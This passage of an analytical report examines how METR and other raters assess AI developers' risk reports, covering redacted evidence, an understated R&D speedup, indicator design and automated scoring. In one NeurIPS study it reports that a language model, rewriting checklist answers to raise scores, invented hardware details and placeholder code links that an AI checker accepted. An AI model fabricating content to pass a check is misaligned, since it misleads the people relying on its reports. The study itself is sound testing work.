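| 5 November 2026, AI's effect on research speed | extensive internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the clearest example of attestation, METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and judged the redactions by the reasons Anthropic had given in public. Readers still couldn't see the missing text, but an outside organization had checked both the text and the reasons for removing it.

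METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows that evidence can be missing even when nothing is blacked out. The report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a survey of 16 staff, and readers saw only summaries of these. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest. It did conclude that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey was poor evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its size and how Anthropic had framed it (METR, 2026).

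The terms of the October 2026 review were less favourable to METR, although the outcome was reassuring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions. A veto makes a favourable review weaker evidence, because the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

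### The redacted assessment of November 2026

METR's largest review of Anthropic was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and time with its researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. A speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

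METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives readers the main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

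The evidence that remains is compatible with METR's conclusion but far from decisive. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's combined score on many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but that this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. He also points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that could slow further progress, so readers can't check METR's claim that it saw no strong ones. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even someone who saw it might not be able to settle the matter.

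Anthropic gave a specific reason for the redactions in this case, but METR's attestation was limited. METR vouches for its own conclusions but recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, unlike in 2025. A reader may infer that a knowledgeable outsider saw substantial private evidence and found a twofold speed-up likely. That should count for a lot, especially since Anthropic broadly agrees. But another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same data, and the public can't check. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

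### How the August report understated the speed-up

METR also found that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The public version stated that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate there just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

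The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses it when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Suppose the estimate was 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, a margin invented for illustration. The chance that the true figure exceeded two would then be about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce this chance, but readers who saw "not yet" could reasonably have assumed the chance was close to zero.

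METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's overall rating may therefore have been right even though the public version of the report gave readers a poor idea of how close the company was to its own limit.

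The August statement was specific, contained a number and may well have been true, so a rater checking for figures would have had no reason to mark it down. But it resembles selective reporting, because Anthropic published its estimate and left out its doubts. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the omission without seeing the private version. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators access to private versions, even when they can't publish everything they read.

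### Withholding from the public and from Parliament

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions concerns competitors, so it does not obviously justify withholding the evidence from officials who would keep it secret. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but wants the US Congress to obtain the full version.

Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026 to ask for the missing information. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) said the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

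Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity does not rule out confidential disclosure to a committee that has to judge the risks to the country, and asked for a private copy by 11 December. Anthropic could argue that every additional reader increases the chance of a leak, or that the committee is less used to guarding technical secrets than METR is, but White makes neither argument in the letter.

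## Indicators that a bare mention cannot satisfy

Raters can't make a developer publish what it wants to keep private, but they can reword a loose indicator so that a bare mention no longer earns a point. The reworded indicator can still have a yes-or-no answer.

### Rewriting an indicator in four steps

A developer can earn the point for the indicator "Does the report describe elicitation?" by writing, "We used state-of-the-art elicitation to bring out the model's full abilities."

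The first step is to list the facts a report must include: what instructions the testers gave the model, which tools it had, how many attempts it made at each task, how much computing time it had, and which safeguards were on. The sentence about state-of-the-art elicitation includes none of these. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) lists similar facts and notes that "custom fine-tuning" is much less informative than a description of the type of data and the method used.

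A developer could still write that the model had "several attempts" and "ample computing time". The second step is therefore to require a number wherever one exists. The report must also explain how the testers combined the attempts. Suppose a model has an independent 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If the testers average ten attempts, its expected score is 20%. If they count a task as solved when any of the ten succeeds, the expected score is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

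The third step is to require a falsification condition. Without one, a developer could describe its test perfectly even if it would have called the model safe whatever the result. STREAM has a separate criterion for this. One reason to put the condition and the test description in the same indicator is that a cut-off means little without the test conditions. A model reaches a cut-off of 16 solved tasks far more easily with ten attempts at each task than with one.

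The last step is to treat unexplained omission as a failure. Some facts could help attackers, so the indicator needs an exception for them, but a narrow one. Otherwise developers could use a stock sentence about security to avoid every requirement. The finished indicator could read:

> For each test that supports a conclusion about risk, does the report state (a) the instructions given to the model, (b) its tools, (c) the number of attempts per task and how the testers combined them, (d) the limit on computing time, tokens or cost per attempt, (e) which safeguards were on, and (f) a result that would have reversed the conclusion? Items (c) and (d) require numbers. "None" is an acceptable answer to (b) and (e). A developer may withhold an item if it names the item, gives a reason specific to that item and publishes an attestation. Any other omission scores 0.

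### Three verdicts on one passage

The following invented passage is much better than a bare mention, but it is incomplete:

> We tested the model's hacking ability on 40 tasks. Testers turned off its refusals, told it to plan each attack step by step, and gave it a web browser and a command line. The model had ten attempts at each task, with ample computing time, and solved 12 tasks at least once. We concluded that it did not need extra safeguards.

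This passage scores 1 under the original indicator because it describes elicitation. It scores 0 under the rewritten indicator because "ample" is not a number and the developer doesn't mention any result that would have changed its conclusion.

A graded criterion, loosely modelled on STREAM's, might award half a mark for reporting the instructions, tools and number of attempts. A full mark would also require the limit on computing time and the exact wording of the prompts, so the passage would get half a mark.

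The table compares it with the bare sentence about state-of-the-art elicitation and with an improved version, in which the developer replaces "ample computing time" with "up to two hours of computing per attempt" and adds, "We had decided to add safeguards if it solved 16 or more tasks."

| Text | Original indicator | Rewritten indicator | Graded criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sentence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
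| Passage as written | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Improved passage | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The original indicator gives all three texts the same score. The rewritten indicator gives 0 to both the bare sentence and a passage with four of the six facts. The graded criterion scores those two differently, but its score doesn't reflect the improvement, because it doesn't cover falsification conditions and the prompts are still missing.

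The improvement matters most to readers, who can now see that the model was four tasks short of the developer's own limit. Raters can also avoid the rewritten indicator's main weakness by publishing the answers to (a) through (f) next to the verdict. A developer that discloses four of the six facts would then get visible credit for them and know which two to add.

### A scale from 0 to 100%

Some raters use many more levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, each with seven possible scores.

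| Score | How the policy treats the subject |
|---|---|
| 0% | no mention |
| 10% | a bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | partial, with sparse detail |
| 50% | moderate, with important gaps |
| 75% | substantial, with minor gaps |
| 90% | comprehensive |
| 100% | the highest possible standard |

The scoring levels are closer together at the ends, partly because the evaluators wanted to distinguish silence from a bare mention. A company that did no more than mention each of the 65 subjects would score 10%, but it would score 100% if each subject had a loosely worded presence indicator instead. Firm commitments ("we will") also score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

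Even this scale doesn't measure whether a policy is good. The evaluators acknowledge that a company could score well for defining capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model before release. They also accept that the boundary between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not always sharp. A scorer applying the scale to the hacking passage would have to decide whether the missing time limit and cut-off are "important gaps" or signs of "sparse" detail.

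### What stricter scoring costs

Stricter scoring takes more time. To apply the original indicator, a scorer has to find one sentence. The rewritten indicator requires six facts for each test, so the scorer has to look for 60 facts in a report with ten tests. Scorers who assign grades also have to justify them. The evaluators of the safety policies read just over 100 pages and wrote more than 100,000 words to explain 780 scores and suggest improvements, or about 130 words for each score.

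Scorers may also disagree more often when an indicator requires several facts. Suppose each scorer overlooks a given fact 3% of the time. If a report contains the one fact an indicator requires, two scorers agree about 94% of the time. If the indicator requires six facts and the report contains them all, they agree only about 72% of the time, because either scorer may have missed one. If the report lacks several of the facts, they would almost always agree on a 0. Disagreements caused by a missed fact are easy to settle, because the scorer who found it can point to it. Disagreements about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50% are harder to settle, because both scorers may have read the same words and judged them differently.

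The policy scoring procedure produced no agreement rate to compare with the Transparency Index's. One researcher scored three of the four subject areas and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The team also published its reasons and the quotations behind each score so that readers could judge for themselves.

A company can dispute a grade more easily than a missing number, especially when other raters disagree. The evaluation gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The evaluators reasonably explain that they scored only written safety policies, while other raters also considered research and model cards. A company can still cite whichever rating it prefers.

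Any change to an indicator's wording makes scores harder to compare across years, as the Index's redesign did. The evaluators of the safety policies promise to keep their method fixed, but they have already changed it once, after a first edition in 2024 that covered all public documents, including system cards. Raters can reduce this problem by recording each fact separately. Anyone with the answers to (a) to (f) for every report can work out what score it would have received under an older, looser indicator, and can apply a new combination of the same facts to earlier years.

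### How developers could game detailed indicators

Developers could respond to a demand for numbers with irrelevant ones. For example, "Our testing programme used 2.3 billion tokens" gives a precise figure, but a reader can't work out from it how long the model had for each task. This sentence would satisfy an indicator that required only "quantitative detail on elicitation", but it fails the rewritten indicator, which requires a particular quantity.

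A developer can also state a relevant number that makes little difference. It could promise to add safeguards if the model solved all 40 tasks on the first attempt, which meets the requirement for a falsification condition but would hardly ever apply. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a cut-off is reasonable. Raters can make this easier by also asking for the scores of human experts and of the previous model. If experts solve 15 tasks on average, a cut-off of 40 is plainly too lenient.

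Templates are a less clear-cut problem. McCaslin and colleagues offer developers a three-page template for reporting their tests. A developer that fills it in truthfully makes its model much easier to compare with others, but its reporting could improve without any improvement in the testing.

In 2024 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, offered authors an AI assistant that checked their answers to a 15-question checklist on matters such as computing resources and access to code. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reports a test of whether authors could fool the assistant. The researchers had another language model use the assistant's feedback to rewrite the answers for 234 papers, leaving the papers unchanged. After three rounds, average scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. For some answers, the language model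 had invented a description of the hardware and a placeholder link to the code, and the assistant accepted both.

The organisers meant the assistant to help honest authors, not catch dishonest ones, so the test doesn't show that people cheated. But honest authors also worked on their checklist answers. Of the 35 who described their planned changes, 14 said they would improve those answers and only six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing.

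Checklists can also fail to match their papers when no AI is involved. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found three papers on animal experiments that came with a completed reporting checklist. The checklists were inconsistent with the papers, and some marked the animals' health and welfare as "not relevant". Three papers is a very small sample, but both studies support having raters score the model report itself and use a developer's form only to find the right page.

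However an indicator is worded, a developer can pass it by lying convincingly. For example, a developer could pass the rewritten indicator by inventing a time limit and a cut-off, and only someone with access to the tests could discover the lie.

### Mistaking completeness for quality

Honest and complete documentation can still mislead people who read only its completeness score. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a system that collects published test results for AI models and shows which details are missing. Its completeness score is the share of 28 fields filled in for a benchmark, and the median across 635 benchmarks was 10.7%. They warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high score as evidence that their evaluations were good.

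MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that tests knowledge and reasoning, has 26 of the 28 fields filled in. Yet 98% of the 5,079 results reported on it lack at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. Two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on this benchmark. Someone who saw only how many fields were filled in might have trusted either score.

Some of the missing settings may exist in places the system doesn't cover, since it draws on an incomplete community database. The system can also make the opposite error, because an accurate entry passes its checks even if it omits something more important. Reuel and colleagues try to discourage misreading by giving no letter grades, pass marks or completeness rankings, but concede they can't fully prevent it. A pass on the rewritten indicator can be misread in the same way.

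### Automated scoring

Software could remove much of the extra work. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used an automated system to search the web for documentation on 50 AI models. Three language models then labelled each subject "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent" by majority vote. The whole exercise cost less than $3. A simple keyword search would have struggled because headings vary so much. In a separate sample of 100 model cards, the researchers found information on how to use a model under 97 different headings.

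Mamirov and colleagues argue that their system is hard to game because superficial statements score lower and a disclosure has to get past three language models. Voting helps only if the models make different mistakes. If each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, but that figure stays at 20% if all three score the same empty phrases too highly.

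The researchers report no comparison with human scorers, and one of their results needs that check. Their system scored xAI at about 80%, about the same as Anthropic, while the Transparency Index gave xAI 14 out of 100. Both scores could be right, because they cover different subjects and different versions of xAI's model. But without human scores for the same documents, readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from lenient scoring.

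Studies in other fields suggest that leniency is a real problem:

- *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026) compared a language model with human scorers on three clinical reports. The model gave an average of 96% and the humans 82%. The model accepted code "available upon request", while the humans wanted a public copy.
- *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested language models on a checklist for reports of medical trials. They were good at confirming what a report contained but poor at noticing omissions, and the best had a kappa of only about 0.28.
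- *AIReg-Bench* (2025) had better results. Ten language models rated 120 excerpts for compliance with the EU's AI Act, and the best was within one point of the typical expert on all but seven. Some of the others were more lenient than the experts.

Missing omissions is the worst fault for this purpose, because a strict indicator exists to catch them.

Wan and colleagues built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and tested it for gathering Transparency Index information, but not for scoring it. The agent searched for disclosures by the six companies that had not submitted reports, while the team searched separately under the same rules. On average, the agent missed information that the team had found on 8 indicators per company, but it found additional information on 13. It did better than the team for five of the companies and equally well for Alibaba.

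The agent was best at finding facts about a model's distribution and use, which companies spread across many web pages. It was weakest on data, labour and computing, where it found something extra on at most one indicator per company and missed up to eight. Wan and colleagues think this is because those facts require a close reading of a few long documents. Details of elicitation are also often deep in a system card, so they may be hard to find for the same reason.

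The agent also returned text that looked relevant but wasn't, a mistake the team mostly avoided. Telling the difference often took expert knowledge. Boilerplate is this kind of text. AI models have improved greatly since Claude 4, so these error rates are probably out of date, but a rater should still measure a newer model's error rates before relying on it.

The rewritten indicator makes that checking easier. A rater can have software quote the words that supply each of the six facts, then use a text search to confirm that the quotations appear in the disclosure. The rater only has to judge six short quotations, and can look more closely for any fact the software didn't find.

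### The case for a strict floor

People who prefer simple indicators can reply that this refinement misses what changes behaviour. A careful judgement that a policy deserves 50% achieves little if the company disputes it and nobody else acts on it. A strict minimum that applies to everyone is easier to explain and enforce, and a company can't argue that it nearly complied.

In scientific publishing, requiring a checklist seems to have worked better than endorsing a guideline. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 animal studies from 2018. Of these, 18 claimed to follow a well-known reporting guideline, and none came close to following it fully. The paper also cites evidence that reporting improved more at ten *Nature* journals that made authors complete a checklist than at similar journals. Journals can refuse to publish a paper, but most raters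 of AI documents have no such power. A regulator or a large customer could make a minimum standard matter much more.

This reply is a strong objection to a seven-level scale, but not to the rewritten indicator, which is itself a strict floor. It also leaves open where to set the floor. An indicator that every developer already passes changes nothing, and developers may dismiss as unrealistic one that none of them can pass for years. Raters can look for a level that at least one company has already reached. Using this method, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculates that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

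Falsification conditions are beyond that level, since none of the model reports that Reed and colleagues examined had them. A rater could require the facts about elicitation immediately and announce that falsification conditions will count from the following year, which would give developers time to choose their cut-offs before they see the results.
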